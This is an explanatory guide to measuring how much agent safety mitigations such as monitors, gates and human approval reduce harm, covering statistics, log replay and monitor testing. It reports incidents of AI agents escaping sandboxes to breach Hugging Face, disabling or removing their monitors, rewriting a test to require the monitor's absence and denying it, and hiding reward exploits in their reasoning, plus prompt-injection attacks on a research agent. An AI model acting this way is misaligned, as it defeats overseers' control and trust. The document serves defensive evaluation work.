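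The margin of error to report depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is wider because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. With five repeats, the fall in the server example has a margin of about ±1.1 points for these 400 jobs and ±1.8 for jobs like them. The developer wants to know about future jobs, so it should report ±1.8.

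Even that margin is too narrow if many jobs are near-copies. Suppose the testers wrote 40 templates and made ten jobs from each. A monitor that handles one job well will probably handle the other nine from the same template well, so the sample contains less information than 400 separate jobs would. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* uses a cluster bootstrap to account for this. Here, the testers would draw 40 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the fall from all the jobs made from them. They would do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

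### Add mitigations one at a time, then together

Developers often add several mitigations at once, and a single comparison then can't show which of them worked. Suppose the server agent's developer also wants a person to approve every deletion. The testers run the 400 jobs under four conditions and get these results:

| Condition | Jobs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| Neither mitigation | 40 |
| Monitor and gate only | 12 |
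| Human approval only | 20 |
| Both | 10 |

Adding approval to the monitor reduces the number of jobs with harm only from 12 to 10, because the person and the monitor mostly catch the same actions. Approval alone halves the harm, so multiplying the two separate effects would have given 6 and overstated the gain from combining them. A test on 400 jobs can't distinguish a difference of two jobs from no effect.

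Each added mitigation doubles the number of possible combinations. With five or more mitigations, testers can run the agent with none, with each one alone, with all of them, and with all but one, leaving out a different one each time. These last runs show what the developer would lose by removing each mitigation.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, show why the intermediate steps matter. They tested agents on 328 partly finished tasks, each cut off just before an earlier agent had done something risky, and counted how often the agent continued safely. With DeepSeek-R1, the plain agent passed 15.6% of the tests, a version with safety instructions in its prompt passed 69.2%, and a version with a second model criticising its proposed actions passed 78.1%. The better prompt alone was enough for most of that gain. With GPT-4o-mini, the three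 figures were 8.5%, 26.8% and 71.6%, so the prompt alone achieved much less. Comparing only the plain and final versions would have shown a gain of more than 60 points for both models and missed this difference.

### Keep some tasks unseen, and check the grader

People who build a monitor tune it on the failures they know about. If the testers then use the same failures, they mostly measure how well the monitor catches what it was tuned to catch. In the server example, the builders tune the monitor on 100 practice jobs, and someone outside the team keeps the other 400 hidden from them for testing. If harm fell by 90% in the practice jobs, from 10 cases to 1, the 70% fall in the unseen jobs would still be the better guide to how the monitor will perform on new jobs. Jobs from the same template should all go into the same set, or the builders will have seen close copies of the test jobs.

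A NIST programme applies this principle to models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026), it tests them on data that their developers can't access, so that the data can't end up in training.

The grader also needs to be checked against human grades. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's grades with human grades on 99 outputs from a research agent. Each grade was 0 for a failed attack, 0.5 for a partial success or 1 for a full success. The model matched the human exactly in 76.8% of cases. It graded lower than the human in 14.1% of cases and higher in 9.1%, but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

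When harm is rare, a grader can agree with a human on most episodes even if it misses the harmful ones. With the monitor on, 3% of the server jobs end in harm, so about three episodes in a random sample of 100 would be harmful. A grader that never reported harm would agree with a human on the other 97. The testers should therefore have a person read every episode that the grader marks as harmful, as well as a random sample of those it marks as safe.

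Evaluators should measure how often the grader misses harm separately for runs with and without the monitor. The grader may treat a message such as "action blocked" as evidence that the run was safe and overlook an earlier deletion. For example, it might find harm in 40 of 400 runs without the monitor and 12 of 400 with it, a fall of 7 percentage points. If it missed no harm without the monitor but 40% of the harm with it, there were really 20 harmful runs with the monitor, and the true fall is 5 points. Hiding the monitor's messages from the grader reduces this risk.

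The monitor should not grade itself either, because it will probably miss the same actions again. In a later experiment, Ghosh and colleagues kept the model that guarded the agent out of the grading for a similar reason. With no defence in place, their chosen grader counted 24% of attacks as successful, while the guard model counted 21%.

### What zero harmful episodes can show

Suppose 300 independent runs with an improved monitor cause no harm. The best estimate of the harm rate is zero, but a rate of 1% is still just plausible. At that rate, the chance of 300 harmless runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

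This holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 jobs repeated ten times each, and each job nearly always had the same result, the limit would be closer to 3/30, or 10%.

A company that runs 100,000 such jobs a year could have 1,000 harmful episodes and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. The testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without harm to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

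This matters most for rare, severe harms. If one job in 10,000 would destroy all of the company's backups, there is a 97% chance that 300 runs would miss it. A clean result rules out, with reasonable confidence, that the disaster is common. To argue that it is rarer still, the developer needs other evidence, such as the monitor's recall on severe actions planted by testers. Without that evidence, the developer can remove the agent's access to the backups.

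### Report safety and usefulness together

A harm rate means little unless the reader also knows how much work the agent did, because an agent that refuses every job or crashes on its first step has a harm rate of zero.

In the server example, the agent completes 280 of the 400 jobs without the monitor (70%) and 224 with it (56%).

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs ending in harm | 40 (10%) | 12 (3%) |
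| Jobs completed | 280 (70%) | 224 (56%) |
| Harmful episodes per 100 completed jobs | 14.3 | 5.4 |

The number of harmful episodes falls by 70%, but the number per completed job falls by 62.5%, from 40/280 to 12/224. The second figure corrects for the harm that disappears only because the agent does less. If the gate had blocked one job in five at random, harmful episodes would have fallen from 40 to 32 and completed jobs from 280 to 224, leaving the rate unchanged at 14.3 harmful episodes per 100 completed jobs.

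That ratio can't replace the figures behind it, because an agent that completed one job in 400 and caused no harm would score zero, the best possible score.

The testers should also report false refusals, meaning harmless jobs that the agent or its gate refuses to carry out. Suppose the agent completed 260 of the jobs harmlessly without the monitor, and the gate wrongly stops 50 of those when the monitor is added. The false refusal rate is 19%. The developer can then see that most of the lost work comes from the gate being too strict, and may be able to fix this by adjusting the monitor's threshold.

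The 14-point drop in completed jobs exceeds the testers' limit of 5 points. They can report that the monitor lowers the harm rate, but under their rule they can't recommend it for use. If the developer adjusts the threshold, the next test needs new jobs, because the results on these 400 will have influenced the monitor.

In AgentCanary, Li and colleagues separately score whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the risk, and whether it completed the legitimate part of the task. Recognition deserves its own score because an agent can avoid harm without noticing the danger. When attackers hid instructions in material that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to read, the model scored above 95 out of 100 for safe outcomes but below 25 for recognising the risk. Li and colleagues expect such an agent to fail when the attack changes, which is plausible, but a low recognition score doesn't prove it.

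They also tested three add-on defences on the same 181 tasks. In a test with hidden instructions, adding one called Shield to the GLM-5 model cut unsafe outcomes from 17 tasks (9.4%) to 9 (5.0%), but successful completions also fell, from 174 (96.1%) to 154 (85.1%). The loss of usefulness is better established than the gain in safety. If all 9 remaining unsafe outcomes were on tasks that had also gone wrong without Shield, the confidence interval for the fall in unsafe outcomes would exclude zero, but if none were, it would include zero. The published totals don't show how many of the 9 had gone wrong before.

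A combined score can hide such a loss. AgentCanary's overall score for these tasks gives 60% of the weight to safe outcomes and 20% each to awareness and usefulness. GLM-5's score rose from 77.4 to 82.0 with Shield, even though it failed on 20 more tasks.

Across the 12 models in the same study, overall security and usefulness rise together, with a correlation of 0.94. Usefulness is part of the security score, but the correlation is still about 0.93 using only the score for safe outcomes. I don't think this contradicts the trade-off in the Shield result. It shows that better models tend to be both safer and more useful, whereas a developer adding a defence keeps the same model and may block some of its good work along with the bad.

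### A guardrail that halved a risk score

In November 2025, Ghosh and colleagues published a before-and-after result that a developer might be tempted to use as a revised score. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches documents and the web and then writes a report, against 22 kinds of attack, and picked out a few to which it was consistently vulnerable. These attacks hid instructions in the material the agent read, telling it to put unrelated links or a phrase such as "SYSTEM COMPROMISED" in its report. The team then added a rule to the agent's prompt against including links or text unrelated to the topic, and the average risk score fell by about half.

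The comparison rightly changed only one thing. However, the new rule describes almost exactly what those attacks try to do, so the test shows that the rule helps against threats its writers already had in mind. The test provides no evidence about the other attacks in the set, such as those that plant false figures in a financial report.

A risk score can also halve without the attack success rate halving. Where the grader could award half marks, the average would fall by half if every fully successful attack became partially successful, even though none failed. With the rule in place, each attack still succeeded completely at least once, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that prompt rules alone give insufficient protection.

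The researchers left the mitigation's effect on usefulness to later work. A research report needs links to its sources, and an agent that applied the new rule too strictly might leave out relevant links. Its risk score would improve, but the test would not show that its reports had become less useful. A fairer re-test would add attacks written by people who had not seen the rule, and ordinary requests for reports that should contain links.

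Their second experiment is stronger evidence because it covers 2,200 attacks in 11 categories of harmful content. Adding prompt rules and a guard model cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%, though this result applies only to attackers who don't adjust to the defences. Ghosh and colleagues describe the loss of completed tasks as minimal, but a developer deciding whether to deploy the agent would learn more from completion rates measured before and after the defences were added.

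## Use existing logs to estimate the effect of a new safety gate

A before-and-after comparison needs hundreds of new runs, and testing a gate on real work exposes customers to its mistakes. A company that already operates an agent can also use the records of its past episodes as evidence. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much those records can show about a gate that has never run, and which new runs are needed to learn the rest.

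How much you can learn from existing logs about a new gate's effect depends mostly on what the gate does after it blocks an action. If it ends the episode (a stopping gate), good logs are enough to determine most of its effect. If it lets the agent try something else (a retry gate), logs usually aren't enough, because they contain no episodes in which the agent had an action refused.

### Replay each episode up to the first difference

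Suppose a monitor has been scoring an agent's proposed actions from 0 to 1, and the existing gate has let every action through. The developer now wants to block any action that scores above 0.94. The developer can replay an old episode without rerunning the agent by applying the new rule to the recorded scores one step at a time and stopping at the first action it would block.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented episode of four actions, which score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The new gate would allow the first two and block the third. Up to that block, the record shows exactly what would have happened under the new gate. The fourth action is no longer good evidence, because the agent took it after doing something the new gate would have prevented.

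Replay sorts all the episodes into three groups:

- In unchanged episodes, the new gate would have allowed every action, so the recorded outcome stands.
- In stopped episodes, the new gate would have ended the run. The outcome is the harm done before the stop, plus whatever the developer assumes about the aftermath.
- In continuing episodes, the new gate would have refused an action and the agent would have carried on in some way that the log does not contain.

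The harm rate under the new gate is then

(harmful unchanged episodes + harmful stopped episodes + harmful continuing episodes) / all episodes

The count for unchanged episodes comes from the log alone, and the count for stopped episodes comes from the log combined with the developer's assumption. Only the continuing episodes need other evidence.

Replay works when the new gate is stricter than the old one, but generally not when it is looser. If the old gate had stopped the episode at the action scoring 0.97, the log would not show what the agent would have done next. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise developers to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe.

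### Decide what a stop is worth

A developer can't learn what happens after a stop from a log that has none, so they have to declare a stop value, the outcome assigned to a stopped episode. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep any harm and cost from before the stop, and add no harm after it.

Assuming that stopped episodes cause no harm can underestimate the harm rate. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, which for some companies is worse than the action the gate blocked. In one log of 1,000 episodes, replay gave a harm rate of 3.9% under a stopping gate, and the gate would have stopped 372 episodes before any harm. If one in six of those stops later led to harm, the rate would be about 10%. Anyone revising a score can use the same calculation to find how many stops would have to lead to harm before the gate missed its target.

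When Zhao and colleagues ran that stopping gate live, 3.0% of 1,000 episodes ended in harm, which is within 3 points of the replay estimate, the margin they had set beforehand. The match was closer for a simulated airline agent that changes customers' bookings, where replay gave 46.25% and live runs 46.17%. As they acknowledge, the 3-point margin is a weak test for the airline agent, because the gate lowered its harm rate by only about 5 points. Neither comparison tests the stop value, because the live runs also ended at the stop and nobody measured what happened afterward.

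### The assumptions behind a replay

Replay assumes that only the gate changes. The agent's users, and everything testers would hold fixed in a fresh comparison, must be the same as when the company recorded the episodes.

Replay also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the gate, and so behaves as it would without it until the gate first blocks something. To test what happens when a developer breaks this assumption by announcing the gate in the agent's prompt, Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with an unannounced stopping gate and with an announced one. The unannounced gate ended 153 runs, very close to what replay had predicted, while the announced gate ended 181. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 12 percentage points.

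Mentioning the gate in the prompt reduced the amount of work the agent completed without making it measurably safer, since 10 in 400 runs were harmful with or without the mention. The agent may have completed less because it learned that a gate existed, or because the extra text changed its behaviour for some unrelated reason. Either way, a developer who plans to tell the agent about a gate needs live runs with that wording in the prompt. An agent that keeps notes between episodes might also learn about a gate without being told.

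### Rerun the blocked episodes from saved states

With a retry gate, the developer can at least work out a range. The low end is the result if no agent does further harm after a refusal, and the high end is the result if every agent with a step left does. If many episodes continue after a refusal, the range may be too wide to be useful.

The developer can narrow the estimate by rerunning only the continuing episodes. This requires a snapshot, a saved copy of the agent's sandbox from just before the blocked action. The developer restores the snapshot, gives the agent its earlier conversation and the refusal, and lets it continue with the new gate in place.

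These reruns are reliable only if the restored files, conversation and number of steps left all match the original. In an early version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to restore episodes from later steps, and all 10 attempts failed their checks. In the main experiment all 3,961 reruns passed, although the file checks covered only part of the file system. For an agent doing real work, some things can't go into a snapshot, such as an email that has already reached a customer or the state of someone else's website.

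Saving a snapshot before every action takes a lot of storage, and most of the snapshots are unnecessary. If a gate blocks scores above some threshold, the first action it blocks always scores higher than every action before it. In the four-action episode, the action scoring 0.30 could never be the first one blocked, because the gate would already have blocked the action scoring 0.97. If the developer is considering only thresholds above 0.9, one snapshot before the 0.97 action is enough. Zhao and colleagues calculate that saving snapshots only before new highs that a gate under consideration could block would have cut their storage from 441 to 173 gigabytes.

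### Two retry gates tested on 7,200 episodes

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran the openly available model Qwen3.5-27B on command-line tasks in a sandbox. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke a written policy, for example by using the network, gaining extra privileges or changing files outside its own folders. A fixed program checked for violations after each command.

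They recorded 7,200 episodes in which the agent could do whatever it proposed, and 34.5% ended in harm. They then estimated the effect of two gates that allowed the agent two retries. The looser gate would have blocked something in 14% of episodes and the stricter one in 41%. They finalized their predictions before examining live runs of both gates on the same 7,200 tasks.

| Method | Harm rate, looser gate | Harm rate, stricter gate |
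|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Counting each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Deleting blocked actions and keeping the rest of the episode | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The stricter gate shows how the calculation works. It left 4,271 episodes unchanged, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92 it acted at the last step, when the agent had no chance to retry, and 23 of those were already harmful. The remaining 2,837 continued, and in the reruns 730 of them ended in harm:

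(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%

If all 2,837 continuing episodes had ended in harm, the rate would have been 45.1%, the top of the log's range. The bottom of the range, 10.0%, implies that about 310 of these episodes were already harmful before the refusal. The reruns therefore found about 420 more in which the agent did harm only after the gate had refused something, and a developer who assumes that a refusal stops the agent would miss them.

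That shortcut understated live harm by 4.3 points for the looser gate and 6.5 points for the stricter one. Deleting the blocked actions overstated live harm by 2.3 and 2.5 points, respectively, because a real refusal changes what the agent does next.

#### Whether the estimates lead to the right decision

Zhao and colleagues had decided to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, with an allowance for sampling error on both. The log alone did not provide enough evidence to decide on either gate. Adding the reruns provided enough evidence to approve the stricter gate and reject the looser one. The live runs led to the same decisions.

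Someone who counted refusals as stops and ignored sampling error would have made the wrong decision about both gates. They would have approved the looser gate because its estimated harm rate, 24.5%, was just below the limit, but that gate let through harm in 28.8% of live runs. They would have rejected the stricter gate because ending every blocked episode understates its completion rate, at 33.4%. Zhao and colleagues added this comparison after seeing the results. Under the full rule, which allows for sampling error, someone who counted refusals as stops would have rejected both gates.

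The reruns also had a small error. Zhao and colleagues compared them with live runs in four settings, and live harm was higher every time, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The differences for the two gates here are probably not due to chance, since their 90% intervals exclude zero. A reviser should allow for this error when an estimate is close to a limit. With a harm limit of 28%, for example, the looser gate would have passed on the rerun estimate but failed on the live result.

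An error of this size makes no difference for the stricter gate. The estimate is 9 percentage points below the 25% limit. About 39% of episodes continued, so the reruns would have had to miss harm in nearly a quarter of those for the true rate to reach the limit.

#### What the reruns cost

The reruns used 15% as many agent calls (requests to the model for its next action) as running both gates live on every task. That comparison overstates the reruns' advantage, because a developer could also run a smaller live test. Zhao and colleagues calculated afterwards that a live test large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns.

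Both comparisons exclude the cost of the original log. If the developer had to produce the 7,200 episodes first, the smaller live test would cost less than half as much as the log and the reruns together. So the method saves money mainly for companies that already have suitable logs.

A company can also rerun a random sample of the continuing episodes. With the stricter gate, rerunning 300 of the 2,837 would have added only about ±2 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall harm rate, which is precise enough when the estimate is 9 points below the limit.

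### What to record for a later revision

The most useful addition to a log is the step at which each harm occurred. Suppose the log of the four-action episode records only that harm occurred. The stop comes too late if the action scoring 0.20 caused the harm, but prevents it if the action scoring 0.30 did. These two cases look identical in the log, and collecting more episodes logged this way does not help.

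Zhao and colleagues measured how much the estimated harm rate rises when a log doesn't record when each harm occurred, using a separate log of 300 episodes and a stopping gate. With the timing, they counted 12 episodes as harmful under the gate, which put the harm rate at no more than 6.4% with 95% confidence. Without it, they had to count 37 episodes as harmful, and the upper bound rose to 15.9%. The gate would have prevented the harm in the other 25 episodes, but a developer couldn't show this without the timing. In a log of 1,000 episodes, removing the timing raised the upper bound from 5.1% to 11.1%.

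The table lists what a developer should keep.

| Record | Its use in a later revision | When the developer can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score for each proposed action | Finding the first action that a new gate would block | When the monitor gives identical scores if run again |
| Harm at each step | Separating harm before a stop from harm after it | When a program can work it out from the recorded actions |
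| Cost at each step | Calculating what the agent spent before a stop | When another record gives the same figure |
| The agent's full inputs, random seeds and serving settings | Running the agent again from a recorded point | When the new rule needs only the recorded scores and actions |
| Snapshots before new highest scores | Finding out what the agent does after a refusal | When the gate only stops episodes |

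In the airline test, the researchers did not need to log when harm occurred, because they could recover the timing in all 1,200 episodes by running their checker on the recorded booking changes. The developer also doesn't need to log the old gate's decisions if it has kept the scores and the rule, since it can recompute the decisions from those. Detailed logs and snapshots may contain customers' data, so the company has to decide who can see them and how long to keep them.

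A log that records every field can still be missing episodes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic later found that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

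When a harm is rare, overlooking one set of transcripts can change the estimate more than sampling error does. The company can avoid this much more easily if it labels each episode at run time with the model, the gate in force and the agent's actual network access.

### Changes that old logs cannot predict

Exact replay is almost useless when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 episodes to see whether it would take the same actions as the old model. The new model reproduced none of the episodes in full, while the old model reproduced all 99. Even the old model reproduced only two after a change in the low-level software that runs it, and one after a change in numerical precision.

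A developer who changes the model and the gate together can't use old logs to estimate the combined effect. The old outcomes can't be carried over to the new model episode by episode, so the developer will usually need new runs from the start. The need for new runs doesn't imply that the new model is more or less harmful.

Long episodes make a retry gate's effect harder to estimate from logs because each extra step is another chance for the gate to refuse something. In a log with up to 40 steps per episode, the share of episodes that a retry gate left unchanged fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. At 40 steps, the log alone narrowed the harm rate only to between 4.3% and 47.3%. The estimate for a stopping gate hardly changed after step 15.

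Logs of agents working alone can also give wrong estimates when several agents share a workspace. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and another finish it. The finishing agent broke the policy in 11.5% of these relays, but in 17.8% of runs when it began with a clean workspace. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave about 11.8%, close to the relay rate. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of relays, whereas multiplying their separate rates gives only 2%, because some tasks are riskier than others and the two agents tend to fail on the same ones.

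All these results come from agents that were not trying to evade the monitor. The agents used fairly small models from one family and worked only in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline. The case for separating unchanged, stopped and continuing episodes doesn't depend on those details, but the close match between reruns and live runs might. An agent trying to evade the gate could learn from each refusal what the monitor catches.

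### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

In October 2026, OpenAI used old records to test whether its expanded monitoring system would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents among its methods for evaluating the system.

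That is much better than what happened. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected the suspicious activity on 19 July.

OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The replay can't establish this because the recording contains only what the agents did when nobody stopped them. The claim that a stop would have prevented the breach is therefore an assumed stop value.

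Events in the weeks before the breach give reason to doubt that assumption. After the 27 June alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days blocked the weaknesses it had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to exchange messages through the same software and reached the public internet.

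The evidence about detection also comes from only one incident. A system that caught only half of such escapes would have a 50% chance of passing this test. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system, so the replay is closer to a test on practice jobs than to one on unseen jobs. Replaying incidents that the monitor's designers had never studied would be a fairer test.

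The replay doesn't show which improvement made the difference either. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools. It also says in its incident report that the guardrails it already used in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Much of the gain may therefore come from monitoring more runs rather than from better detectors. OpenAI could check this by running its older monitors on the same recording.

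Replaying only harmful activity doesn't measure the false alarm rate. If the expanded system would also have raised hundreds of alerts about harmless evaluations that week, staff might have dismissed the one that mattered. Replaying ordinary runs from the same period would show how many alerts staff would have had to handle.

Finally, the agents in a recording can't react to a new gate. In July they were sharing credentials and techniques through an improvised message board, so an agent that noticed a paused run might have warned others. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their training rewards while writing reasoning that hid it. An agent that does this would leave a monitor less evidence than the July recordings contain.

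The replay therefore justifies recording one successful detection of a known incident, but not lowering the harm rate. In September, the monitors flagged a live escape within 15 minutes, which is better evidence of how the system works with staff on duty.

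## Test the monitor, the human approver, the logs and the stop mechanism

A before-and-after comparison shows how much harm a set of mitigations prevents, but it usually contains too few harmful actions to show how each mitigation fails. Testers can find out by planting harmful actions and recording how each mitigation responds. A mitigation gets credit for its performance in these tests, not for being installed. The Vanguard USA reports that in October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST, urged operators to test and attack their control measures before deploying them.

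### Keep the agent in the test

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring around them while doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases. A researcher had told one agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, not to post messages in the workplace chat. The agent eventually treated safety alerts as messages and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert.

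The other agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, removed the monitor while copying existing code. It also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

A test of either monitor on recorded actions would have missed these failures, because a recording can't switch off the monitor that reads it.

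OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). But nothing stopped either run automatically, and neither case received the top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team. OpenAI already required an automatic reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. It has since given Auto-Review specific instructions about monitoring. This is a sensible fix, but a revised score should not count it until someone has measured how often it works.

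To measure it, testers can give the agent jobs that involve its own monitoring, such as moving a service to new code or tidying up noisy alerts. After each job, they check whether the monitor is still running, then plant a harmful action and see whether a person receives the alert. If the monitoring fails in 12 of 200 such jobs, the failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The testers should keep these checks where the agent can't edit them, and should also count how often Auto-Review blocks engineers' legitimate changes to the monitor.

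OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it. OpenAI plans to investigate by running paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. In one possible pair, an agent would copy the same code twice, once with a safety monitor in it and once with an equally important part unrelated to safety, such as billing records. An agent that drops both equally often is probably careless, but one that drops the monitor far more often is a bigger problem, because its monitoring may tend to fail in the episodes where it does harm.

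### Count false alarms at the real rate of harm

Testers need different samples to measure a monitor's recall and its false alarm rate. They measure recall on planted harmful actions, and a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a monitor flags 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Testers measure the false alarm rate on ordinary work, and they need thousands of actions because even a low rate can produce many alerts.

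Consider a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. An agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are real. If testers had tried the same monitor on 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, it would have flagged 90 harmful actions and about one harmless one, so 99% of its alerts would have been real. That 99% would be a correct measurement, but it applies only where half of all actions are harmful.

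Improving recall hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. Perfect recall would raise it only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

If the monitor raises more alerts than people can review, the company will also miss some of the harmful actions it flags. At five minutes per alert, 1,089 alerts take one person about 91 hours. Two people working eight-hour shifts can review 192 of them. If the 100,000 actions are one day's work and the two people pick alerts at random, they will reach about 16 of the 90 real ones, so the company will find about 16% of the harmful actions even though the monitor's recall is 90%.

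One solution is to have a second, more careful monitor check the first one's alerts before they reach the staff. If it passes on 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the staff receive about 185 alerts, and 46% of them are real, but overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

OpenAI's layered monitoring works on this principle. The first stage uses lightweight detectors called activation probes, and OpenAI accepts false alarms from them in order to miss less, NDTV Profit reports. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work such as evaluations, training runs and internal coding, a further layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before anyone alerts a human responder.

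Each layer can miss harmful actions, so testers should plant some at the start and count how many reach a person. Multiplying the layers' recalls gives the overall recall only if testers measured each layer on the cases that the previous one passed on. They should also record the severity rating that each planted action receives. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 but gives only 30 a rating high enough for someone to be paged, recall is 30% for harm that needs an immediate response.

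Staff reports are a weaker check. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran an earlier monitor on tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and said it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Even if those reports were a random sample of all the harmful interactions, ten reports with no misses would be consistent with a recall as low as 74%. They probably weren't random, because employees report what they notice, and the cases hardest for people to notice may also be hard for a monitor.

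Testers also need to measure a monitor's recall again for each new model. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. As an example, OpenAI says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Recall measured on an older model may therefore overstate the monitor's recall on Astra. Testers can find out how much a monitor depends on the reasoning by hiding the reasoning and measuring recall on the actions alone.

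If a developer lowers a model's reward during training whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide its misconduct. Alerts would then fall, which would look like an improvement. To avoid this, OpenAI keeps flagged examples in training and leaves their reward unchanged. A reviser who sees alerts fall after training should ask whether the monitor's flags affected the reward or led the developer to remove examples.

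### Sample what the monitor let through

Planted actions measure recall only for the kinds of harm testers thought to plant. To find other kinds, a company can take a random sample of the activity the monitor did not flag and examine it more closely.

OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes to the reviewer model because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

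In the example above, a 5% sample of the unflagged actions would contain about 4,950 actions. Each of the ten harmful actions the monitor missed has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Finding no harmful actions in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the monitor misses few. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to about 60 missed actions (3 / 0.05). If the monitor caught 90 harmful actions and missed 60, its recall would be only 60%.

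A longer period gives a better estimate. Over 2 million actions at the same rates, the monitor would flag 1,800 harmful ones and miss 200. A 5% sample would contain about ten of the missed ones, and the company would calculate:

estimated misses = 10 / 0.05 = 200

estimated recall = 1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%

The sample could have contained between 5 and 18 of them by chance alone, so the 95% interval for recall is about 83% to 95%.

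The company can often get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from actions just below the monitor's threshold, where misses are most likely. It might read half of those actions and one in 100 of the rest. Each harmful action it finds counts as 2 in the first group and as 100 in the second.

These calculations assume that whoever reads the sample recognises every harmful action in it. A reader who recognises 80% would find eight of the ten, and the company would estimate 160 misses instead of 200. If the reader misses the same kinds of harmful action as the monitor, the sample will not reveal them. The company should therefore give some of the sample to people, or to a model from a different family.

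OpenAI can use its 5% sample to find what its probes miss, but not what its reviewer misses. For the training runs and Codex traffic that skip the probes, it could run a corresponding test by sampling the activity that the reviewer clears.

### Check coverage and delay

Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that the monitor checks. A monitor with 90% recall that covers 95% of activity catches 85.5% of harmful actions if they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. If half of the harmful actions occur in the unmonitored 5%, it catches only 45%.

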